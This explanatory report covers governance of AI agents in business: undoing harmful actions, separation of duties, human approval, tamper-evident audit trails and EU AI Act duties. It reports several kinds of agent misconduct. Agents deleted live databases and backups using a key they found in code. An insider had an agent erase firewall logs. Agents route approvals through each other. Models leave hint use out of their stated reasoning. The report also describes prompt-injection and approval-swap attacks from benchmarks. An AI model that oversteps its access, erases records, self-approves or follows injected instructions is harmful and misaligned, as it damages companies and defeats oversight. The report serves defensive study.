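In April 2026, a programming agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds and then apologised, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and the agent as Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Smith writes that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the database, then deleted it and the backups.

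A saga could not have helped, because the only way to compensate for a deletion is to restore a copy. PocketOS had made copies, but by Smith's account the agent could delete those too. Any recovery therefore depended on data the agent couldn't reach, such as older copies elsewhere or whatever the hosting company had kept.

In July, Claude Opus 5 wiped another live database after mistaking it for a test version. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups restored only part of the data. A backup contains only what existed when someone made it, so a company that copies its ledger every night can lose a day of entries.

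A company can protect itself by keeping backups in a separate account whose key no agent can obtain. It can also hide deleted data immediately but erase it only after, say, seven days. Employees should regularly restore a backup to a spare machine and check that the data is complete.

### When undoing causes new problems

Reversing an agent's change can erase work that other people have since built on it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved original. This erased the later edit every time. In another test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so simply comparing the two states would have suggested that the recovery had succeeded.

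Suppose the procurement agent enters a wrong phone number for supplier B, and a colleague then updates the supplier's address. Restoring the whole record would also bring back the old address. The software should restore only the phone number, and only if it is still the one the agent entered. If someone has changed it again, a person should decide what to do.

Other people's reactions to an agent's action are harder to reverse than the action itself. Another department may see that the budget is fully reserved and postpone a purchase, and a supplier may ship goods after receiving a payment notice. This can happen in a saga because each step takes effect before the whole task has succeeded.

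A compensating action can also fail for lack of permission, for example if the agent's token has expired. In Tallam's architecture, permission for an action includes permission to compensate for it. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead treats compensation as a new action that needs its own authorisation. Tallam's approach makes recovery faster, but an attacker who could make a task fail could also trigger refunds and cancellations. A company could allow automatic compensation, such as releasing a budget reservation, within its own systems and require new authorisation whenever compensation would send money or messages outside the company.

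## Who should approve an agent's actions?

Some payments can't be recovered, so someone should approve large ones beforehand. Accountants keep the approver separate from whoever requested the payment, a rule called separation of duties. The rule works because of how people behave, and agents don't always behave like people.

### Separation of duties among people

Banks and accounts departments often apply the rule as the four-eyes principle, which requires a second person to approve a large payment. Clark and Wilson applied the rule to business computers in their 1987 security model. They argued that military security was mainly about keeping secrets, whereas businesses worried more about fraud and error.

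The Clark-Wilson model lets people change important records only through approved programs. The computer keeps a list of which users may use which programs to change which records. One entry might let a clerk record invoices, and another might let a manager approve payments. Somebody has to certify that the list assigns conflicting duties to different people, and whoever certifies a program may not run it.

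Clark and Wilson gave the example of a purchase, which involves authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. A person who did all four steps could order goods from a fictitious company and pay for them without any delivery. If a different person does each step, the fraud requires a conspiracy.

NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, includes separation of duties as control AC-5. An organisation must document which duties it wants to separate and set access permissions to match. NIST presents the control as a way to reduce abuse "without collusion", so its main limit is that people can still get around it by working together.

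Collusion among people is difficult and risky. A dishonest clerk has to find a willing partner, share the money and trust the partner to keep quiet, and anyone who refuses may report the clerk. Each person also signs under their own name and can lose their job for approving a payment they didn't check.

### How agents can defeat the rule

Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post from a risk management software vendor, points out that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". Suppose one agent can draft payments, another can check their format and a third can submit any payment that passes. Each permission looks reasonable in a review, but together the agents can pay anyone.

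Kovrr recommends separating the identities that propose actions from those that approve them, with no way to delegate authority from one group to the other. For example, the authorisation server could refuse to issue an approval token to any sub-agent that the procurement agent created. This prevents self-approval, but it doesn't make the approver's judgement independent.

Two agents that run on the same model are likely to misread an invoice in the same way. If both read a forged email about a supplier's new bank account, it may fool both. Running them on different models only partly solves this, because an attack written for one model can work on another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested hidden instructions optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 on other models. The instructions succeeded in 19.03 percent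 of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with full access, but in only 0.09 percent on average against Anthropic's newer models without added safeguards.

Agents also have no job to lose if they approve something they shouldn't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents jointly approving a payment that turns out to be wrong. Investigators struggle to find which agent caused the error because each made a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented.

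### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore have a larger share of their remaining mistakes in common.

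The effect on a second approval depends on both accuracy and correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models both accept something false:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of bad payments that each model would approve, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model approves 5 percent of bad payments. If their errors were uncorrelated, both would approve 0.25 percent of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both would approve about 2 percent.

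In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Using the lower figure in the example reduces the joint error only to 1.5 percent, while keeping the same family but cutting each model's error rate from 5 to 2 percent reduces it to 0.7 percent. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than a checker from another company. The tests, in which 15 models judged true and false claims, also showed little or no benefit from mixing families.

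Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth about as much as this number of independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 provide about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. By Kohli's estimate, panels of ten people provided four to six independent votes. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so the error rates don't apply to invoices, but people's errors were clearly less alike than the models'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar contrast in forecasting: three models' errors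 had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted.

A company that uses several models to approve payments should probably give each one a veto instead of counting votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. But on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. Holding a payment whenever any model objects would use knowledge that only a few of the models have, but it would also hold more valid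 payments. If five models each wrongly objected to 3 percent of valid payments, independently of one another, the company would hold about 14 percent of them.

### Matching the approver to the stakes

The cyber agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, they recommend that a person approve as well.

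For the procurement agent, changing a delivery date might require approval from two more agents, and paying a new supplier might also require approval from an accounts manager. The agencies don't specify how many agents must agree or whether they should use different models. Three copies of one model reading the same email would satisfy the recommendation but add little protection.

The approving agents would be more useful if each had different information. One could compare the invoice with the contract, and another could compare it with the warehouse's delivery record. Neither would read the supplier's email or the procurement agent's explanation. The company should also consider hiding the agents' verdicts until the accounts manager has decided, because seeing three approvals may discourage the manager from looking for a problem.

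### An experiment with four separate roles

The approver can be a set of fixed rules instead of a language model. For *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system with four roles for an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks for a person's approval. An executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor regularly reviews the records. The gate uses fixed rules, and the agent can't change the gate, the rules or the records. Jing compares the design to imperial China's Three Departments, which separately drafted, reviewed and carried out government orders.

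An approval in this system covers the exact contents of the file that will run, and the executor accepts it only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were needed. In an early version, an attacker could get a harmless file approved, then replace it with a harmful one and run that. With an executor that rechecked the file, the system blocked 90.3 percent of attacks on approvals, up from 61.3 percent. For the same reason, a manager's approval of $18,400 for one account should not work for another account or for a second payment.

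The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing tested eight versions of the system, from no controls to the full design inside an operating-system sandbox. For comparison, three language models, prompted to require explicit approval before anything dangerous, judged 150 of the cases five times each.

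| System | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| Prompt only, Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% |
| Prompt only, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 0% |
| Prompt only, GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% |

The results for the three models look worse than they are because Jing counted every request for approval as permission, assuming the agent would approve its own request. A model that asked for approval as prompted therefore scored the same as one that ran the command. The scores reflect what could happen when nobody else answers such requests, not how often the models ignored the instruction. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same verdict in all five runs for only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases.

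The sandbox produced the largest improvement that could be clearly isolated, cutting successful attacks from 30.8 percent to a simulated 7.7 percent. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it (7.6 percent) had an effect, but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the file was on a different drive. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of ordinary tasks, mostly because it blocked work in folders that the gate allowed.

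The experiment supports separating a model from the software that approves and carries out its actions. It is weak evidence about whether one agent can safely approve another's actions, because Jing excluded collusion between agents. No person reviewed the requests, and all the tests ran on a single Windows computer.

### Requiring evidence from independent sources

A fixed rule can check the amount of an invoice but not whether the goods arrived. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes a way to supply such facts. The agent plans freely but has no authority to carry out certain actions, such as large payments. Before one of these can go ahead, the agent has to collect signed evidence from independent sources, much as a doctor needs a valid licence and a drug-interaction check before prescribing some medicines.

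For supplier B's $18,400 invoice, this could work as follows:

1. The agent declares the payment it wants to make, including the amount and account number. A separate service, the governance hub, gives this request a random identifier and returns a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent takes the identifier to each source. The purchasing system confirms the order and price, the warehouse confirms the delivery, the supplier register confirms the account number and a manager approves the payment.
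3. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, using a private key that the agent doesn't have.
4. The agent delivers the answers to the hub, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times. It refuses the request if anything is missing or out of date.
5. The hub applies a fixed policy to the signed facts. If the policy permits the payment, the hub makes it or gives the agent a token that covers only this payment.

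The policy could be a short Cedar rule:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount == context.order_price &&
  context.goods_received &&
  context.account_verified &&
  context.manager_approved
};
```

The agent can carry the evidence but can't forge it or reuse it from an earlier invoice. If the forged email leads the agent to declare the fraudster's account number, the supplier register won't confirm the number and the hub won't pay. This borrows the structure of separation of duties. Clark and Wilson wanted different people to handle the order, the delivery and the payment, and here separate systems provide the evidence for each.

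The method depends on the sources being independent and accurate. The hub can verify that the warehouse system signed a statement, but not that the boxes contained 400 chairs. If the procurement agent can edit the supplier register, it can create its own evidence, so its access to every source must be read-only. Many companies keep orders, deliveries and supplier details in one finance system. If an attacker took over that system, three signatures from it would be worth little more than one.

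*Governing Actions, Not Agents* acknowledges that an agent could still make a properly documented payment for a bad reason, or divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass the checks. Contacting several services also takes time, so the method suits large payments better than routine ones. The proposal comes with a working prototype but no measurements of how well it stops attacks.

### Do people notice dangerous requests?

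Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

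Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company published these figures when it made the checker the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention approval fatigue, which can lead people to stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect of the command clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals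 may reflect habit or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. An agent given more freedom after a long run of approvals may therefore have gained it through users' inattention.

People outside software also approve too many actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action let through 40.3 percent of the overreaching ones. Another group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw fewer requests but let through about 60 percent, mainly because 114 of their 140 rules told the agent to ask, which only postponed the decision.

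Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine, can affect even an alert reviewer. In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that this bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Adding a second human approver is therefore not a complete remedy either.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

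Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, the article applies the four-eyes principle by requiring at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

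Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness won't be enough if Parasuraman and Manzey are right. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company has to decide how to show that its oversight is effective.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties probably won't apply to an agent that only pays invoices, but they probably would apply to one that screens job applicants, since the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring and credit scoring.

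### When human approval works better

Supporters of human approval can reply that these failures come from asking people too often and telling them too little. Kaptein and colleagues consider approval useful when a policy requests it selectively and gives the reviewer the relevant history. The reviewer can then use judgement that no fixed rule captures. Claude Code's users seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. They reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

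Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what reviewers need to see. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from supplier invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file and ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a reviewer can't tell from the request that anything is wrong.

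Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
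| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. It is less certain that stating the combined effect helped more than showing the full log, because the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers found both detailed screens much more tiring than the short description. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test, the software that worked out the effects missed about 11 percent of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning of those.

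At 33 seconds each, reviewing the procurement agent's 30 payments a day would take about 17 minutes. Reviewing 600 tool calls would take five and a half hours, and few people could stay attentive for that long. But reducing the number of requests isn't enough by itself, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment missed the dangerous command even early in a session. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated tired reviewers and found that fewer requests help only if the ones that remain are the ones that matter.

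For the procurement agent, one important approval is for a payment to a recently changed bank account. The reviewer's screen should show the old and new account numbers, the email that prompted the change and the payment amount. To approve the payment, the reviewer could have to enter the account number that the supplier gives over the phone. The company could also occasionally add fake bad requests that involve no real money to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch.

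## What records must an agent leave, and what do they prove?

If a payment to supplier B turns out to be wrong, someone has to work out what happened, perhaps months later and without access to every system involved. An audit trail is a record of who did what, when and on whose authority. Tallam distinguishes it from an ordinary log, which contains whatever programmers thought to include for finding bugs. Audit records share one format, cover every decision and make later changes detectable.

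### What an auditor needs to reconstruct

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. For the $18,400 invoice, the auditor would need records of Maria's request, her delegation to the agent, the agent and model versions, the documents the agent read, the policy engine's decision, the manager's approval, and the payment and its result.

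The context includes failed attempts. If the policy engine refuses the $18,400 payment and the agent then makes two payments of $9,200, a log of successful actions will show only two ordinary payments below the limit. According to Nian and colleagues, current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs as separate stages.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied. For example, if a log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from it whether a manager approved a payment, no matter how many entries the log has. A company should therefore start with its rules and work out which fields each one needs.

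### A sample record

The gateway that checks the procurement agent's tool calls could write this record of the payment:

```
{
  "record": "gw-000318",
  "trace": "invoice-task-8841",
  "time": "2026-12-01 10:04:12",
  "request": "Deal with supplier B's invoice",
  "on_behalf_of": "maria",
  "agent": "procurement-agent, version 3.2",
  "model_requested": "vendor-model-latest",
  "model_reported": "vendor-model-2026-11-04",
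  "inputs": {
    "invoice": "hash 9f2c...",
    "contract": "hash 41ab...",
    "prompt": "hash d870..."
  },
  "policy": { "rules": "payments-17", "decision": "allow" },
  "approval": {
    "by": "accounts-manager-02",
    "time": "2026-12-01 10:02:40",
    "covers": "18400 USD to account ending 4471"
  },
  "action": "create_payment, 18400 USD, account ending 4471",
  "result": "accepted, payment P-55120",
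  "previous_hash": "c35d...",
  "signature": "gateway-key-1, 77e0..."
}
```

The gateway writes the record because the agent might leave something out or delete the record if told to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

The record has two fields for the model because a vendor can change the model behind a name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool, TRACE, that records both the model requested and the one the provider reports. TRACE also saves the complete prompt before each model call, so researchers can check what the agent received instead of guessing from its output. In the sample record, the inputs are hashes, short codes computed from each document. The company stores the documents elsewhere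 and can use the hashes to check that nobody has changed a document.

The result, "accepted", means only that the finance system has taken the request. When the bank confirms the payment, the gateway should add a second record that refers to the first. Tallam's design also handles corrections by adding new records rather than editing old ones.

### Record-keeping in finance and medicine

Regulators have long worried about firms that alter their own records. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires American brokers to keep records for set periods, such as six years for ledgers and three for business messages. When the SEC allowed electronic storage in 1997, it required a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, firms may instead use a system that logs every change or deletion and when it happened, and can recreate the original record.

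In 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration adopted similar rules, known as 21 CFR Part 11, for electronic records about medicines, medical devices and other products it regulates. The computer must record the time of each entry, change and deletion, and a change must not obscure the earlier information. Each electronic signature belongs to one person and must include the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval.

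Companies can apply the protections against overwriting directly to agents' records, but signatures prove less when agents make them. A manager who signs an approval accepts responsibility for it, whereas a signature made with an agent's key shows only that software with access to the key produced it. The older rules also cover familiar kinds of record, such as ledgers, so someone still has to decide whether an agent's abandoned plan or search result belongs in the permanent record.

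### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash function turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text produces a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. Haber and Stornetta used hash functions in 1991 to build a time-stamping service that couldn't secretly backdate a document. They included the previous code in the calculation of each new one:

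*h*₁ = H(entry 1)
*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2)
*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

Suppose a manager approved a payment to the account ending 4471, but the money went to another account. An employee later edits the approval to hide the difference. The codes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Original text | Original code | Text after the edit | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
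| 1 | Agent requests a payment of $18,400 | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager approves account ending 4471 | b09a | Manager approves account ending 9035 | 52d7 |
| 3 | Finance system pays account ending 9035 | e3f4 | Unchanged | 1a86 |

An auditor who recomputes the codes gets 52d7 for the second entry, but the log has b09a. The employee could replace that code too, but then the third would no longer match. Someone with full access to the log could recompute every later code and leave a consistent chain. To catch this, someone else needs a copy of the latest code, e3f4. Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing such codes in the *New York Times* in 1995.

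An outside copy also reveals whether someone has removed the end of the log. Tallam deleted one random record from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone detected 88.2 percent of the deletions. It missed deletions of the last record because no later record depended on it. Regularly certifying the latest code raised detection to 100 percent. Random deletion probably overstates how well the chain works alone, because an attacker hiding a recent action would deliberately delete the end of the log.

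In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a logging system designed for the case where an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. The system protects each entry with a secret key, then derives the next key from it and destroys the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can check every entry. The intruder can't forge entries from before the break-in but can write false ones afterwards.

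A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent pays someone without going through the gateway, the gateway's log will omit the payment and still pass every check. The company can find such a payment by comparing the log with its bank statement. For calls that go through the gateway, the gateway can write one entry before it sends the request and another when it gets the result. A first entry without a second then shows that something is missing. Nian and colleagues suggest similar markers for each stage of a task, but they consider it an open problem to distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

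### Linking steps across agents

The procurement agent's sub-agent, the contract checker, and the finance system each keep their own records. Distributed tracing connects these records. Engineers developed it to find slow or failing parts of large websites. The first program gives the task an identifier, and every program that works on the task passes it on. Each step also records which step started it. The identifier in the sample record is "invoice-task-8841", and the contract checker's records would contain it too.

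Tracing systems often keep only a sample of requests, which is enough to find a slow server. The first version of Dapper, Google's tracing system, kept about one request in 1,024. An auditor can't rely on a sample, because a single fraudulent payment probably won't be in it. Tracing for agents therefore needs to record every action, or at least every action that changes something.

A trace shows the order of steps but not which information each one relied on. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, can represent both. It has three basic classes, as *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains: entities, which are pieces of data; activities, which are processes; and agents, which are the people or software responsible for them. For a payment after the forged email about a new bank account, the main links would be:

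- payment record → *wasGeneratedBy* → payment step
- payment step → *used* → account number
- account number → *wasDerivedFrom* → forged email
- payment step → *wasAssociatedWith* → procurement agent
- procurement agent → *actedOnBehalfOf* → Maria

An investigator could follow these links back from the payment to the email, then forward to any other payment that used the same account number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes PCAS, a system that records such links as each step runs and can use them to repair only what a bad step affected. The number of links grows quickly when an agent searches thousands of documents, so searching the links can take too long. One remedy is to keep every link for risky actions and only a summary for other actions.

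If supplier B's invoice lists 400 chairs and the warehouse record shows 350 received, PROV can record that the agent used both documents, but not that they disagree. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes adding relations for when one piece of evidence supports or contradicts another. "Used" may also mean only that a document was in the prompt, because the record doesn't show how much it influenced the model.

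When agents from several organisations work together, someone has to keep the audit trail connected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. It recommends that developers build the logging and that the organisations using the agents protect the logs and set up alerts. Each record should identify the records before and after it, so that an auditor can tell where any are missing.

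### How traceable are today's agents?

Nian and colleagues compared 11 earlier approaches to testing, monitoring or auditing AI systems. None fully answered all five of the researchers' questions, and only two protected the evidence with cryptography or something similar. Nian and colleagues also report a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which found 617 security weaknesses, 44 percent of them critical. In 64 percent of the cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model.

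The scan suggests that many developers haven't dealt with basic problems that can make records unreliable. This evidence is indirect, because the scan looked for security weaknesses and didn't test whether an auditor could reconstruct a real task. Several of the projects are also research software.

Better records don't have to slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a gateway that checks tool calls and writes signed, hash-chained records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Its records identified the program that made each call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the call.

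The researchers also tested a way to recover some evidence without a log, by hiding statistical signals in the text each agent writes. In the main tests, the method linked 82 to 87 percent of the text to the right agent. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, its success rate at identifying agents was only 21.5 to 24.5 percent, compared with at most 4.2 percent for other methods. Even a perfect version could only help show which agent wrote what, not whether the agents followed the rules.

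### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article leaves most of the contents open, but logs for remote biometric identification systems must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

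Under Article 19 of the AI Act, companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name (providers) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises a matching duty for organisations that use the systems (deployers). A company that rents an agent might not control the logs, so its contract should give it access to them.

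The amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies to these logging duties too:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Screening job applicants, scoring people's credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

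Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors often replace the models their agents run on, so an agent could lose its exemption if a new model counts as a significant change.

Companies also lack a finished standard for what the logs should contain. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the quality management standard came out that month, but the other standards that will let companies show compliance were still in development.

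*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together. Many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which these logs don't capture. If an agent ranks job applicants, for example, a log of the rankings doesn't show whether the recruiter read any applications. Regulators may accept less than the paper recommends, but a company that records only system events takes a risk.

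### One control, several frameworks

Companies often have to satisfy several sets of rules at once. To avoid collecting separate evidence for each, they map one technical control to requirements in several frameworks. A signed record of every tool call could support all of these:

| Framework | Requirement it supports | What an auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of events | Do the events reveal the system's risks? |
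| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | Did the company choose the right events? |
| SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service provider's controls | Monitoring for unusual activity | Does anyone act on the alerts? |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Protection of audit records | Can the agent act without creating a record? |

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* gives a finer mapping, linking a single log of a model's inputs and outputs to three parts of Article 12: finding inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, detecting gradual changes after release and monitoring the system's operation.

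Successfully mapping a control to a requirement shows that the control exists and is relevant, but it is much weaker evidence that the control prevents or detects harm. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it doesn't show that a particular agent is safe. Some SOC 2 reports cover only the design of controls on one date. Others test whether the controls worked over several months, which is better evidence, but a log can work throughout that period even if nobody acts on it, just as nobody acted on Knight Capital's error emails.

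IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer, state their authority to decide, list the events that require intervention and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A company could test its logs by planting a wrong payment in a copy of its finance system and timing how long an employee takes to find the payment and explain it from the records alone.

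### An agent's stated reasons

The Singapore consensus recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, as well as its actions. *AgentTrace* (2026), a proposed logging format, also includes "cognitive" traces alongside records of operations and their context. Logged reasoning can help an investigator, but it isn't a reliable account of why the agent acted.

In 2025 Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answers and checked how often a model that used a hint mentioned it in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Newer models may do better, but an auditor cannot tell whether a particular explanation is complete.

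The company should therefore store the agent's reasoning separately from the facts the gateway observed, then compare the two. If the agent wrote that the price matched the contract but the log shows it never opened the contract, the explanation is false. If it did open the contract, the explanation may be true, but the log can't prove that the agent paid because the price matched.

### Too much to read

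The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured. Much of the repetition comes from the prompt, which contains the earlier steps each time the software queries the model. If a task has *n* model calls and each adds *k* tokens (words or parts of words), saving the full prompt every time stores

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. With 200 calls and 500 new tokens per call, that is about 10 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The company can save each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash, which makes the log smaller without losing anything.

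People still can't read all the records, and reading entries one at a time won't reveal a violation that lies in a combination of steps. Software has to search for suspicious sequences and pass a few to a person. That search can miss things, as Anthropic's first search for its test incidents did.

### How long to keep the records

Keeping the procurement agent's records for years helps investigators, but the records may contain employees' names, private messages and the bank details of self-employed suppliers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. A company can refuse erasure when another law obliges it to keep the data, but it will have more difficulty justifying keeping complete prompts for ten years in case they prove useful.

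Deletion can also break a hash chain. Tallam recommends keeping enough of the old hashes to verify the remaining records, or accepting that nobody can verify entries from before a certain date. A company can also leave personal data out of the chain from the start. The chain then contains only a hash of supplier B's email, and the company stores the email elsewhere and deletes it when it is due for deletion. The rest of the chain remains valid, though nobody can check the contents of the email any more.

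The hash may still count as personal data, especially if the original is short. Someone could compute the hash of every possible phone number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each item before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company deletes the value along with the item.

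## How does control theory shape the supervision of agents?

Audit records help a company explain a wrong payment months later, but a supervisor has to correct an agent while it is still working. Control theory helps engineers work out how fast a supervisor must react, when it should step in and which failures it can't prevent.

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop compares what is happening with what should be happening, then acts on the difference:

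| Part of the loop | Heating | Supervised procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A room at 20°C | Valid invoices paid on time, to the right accounts |
| Controller | Thermostat | The gateway's rules and the accounts manager |
| Action | Run the heater | Let the agent pay invoices within its limits |
| Measurement | Thermometer reading | Delivery records, bank statements and complaints |
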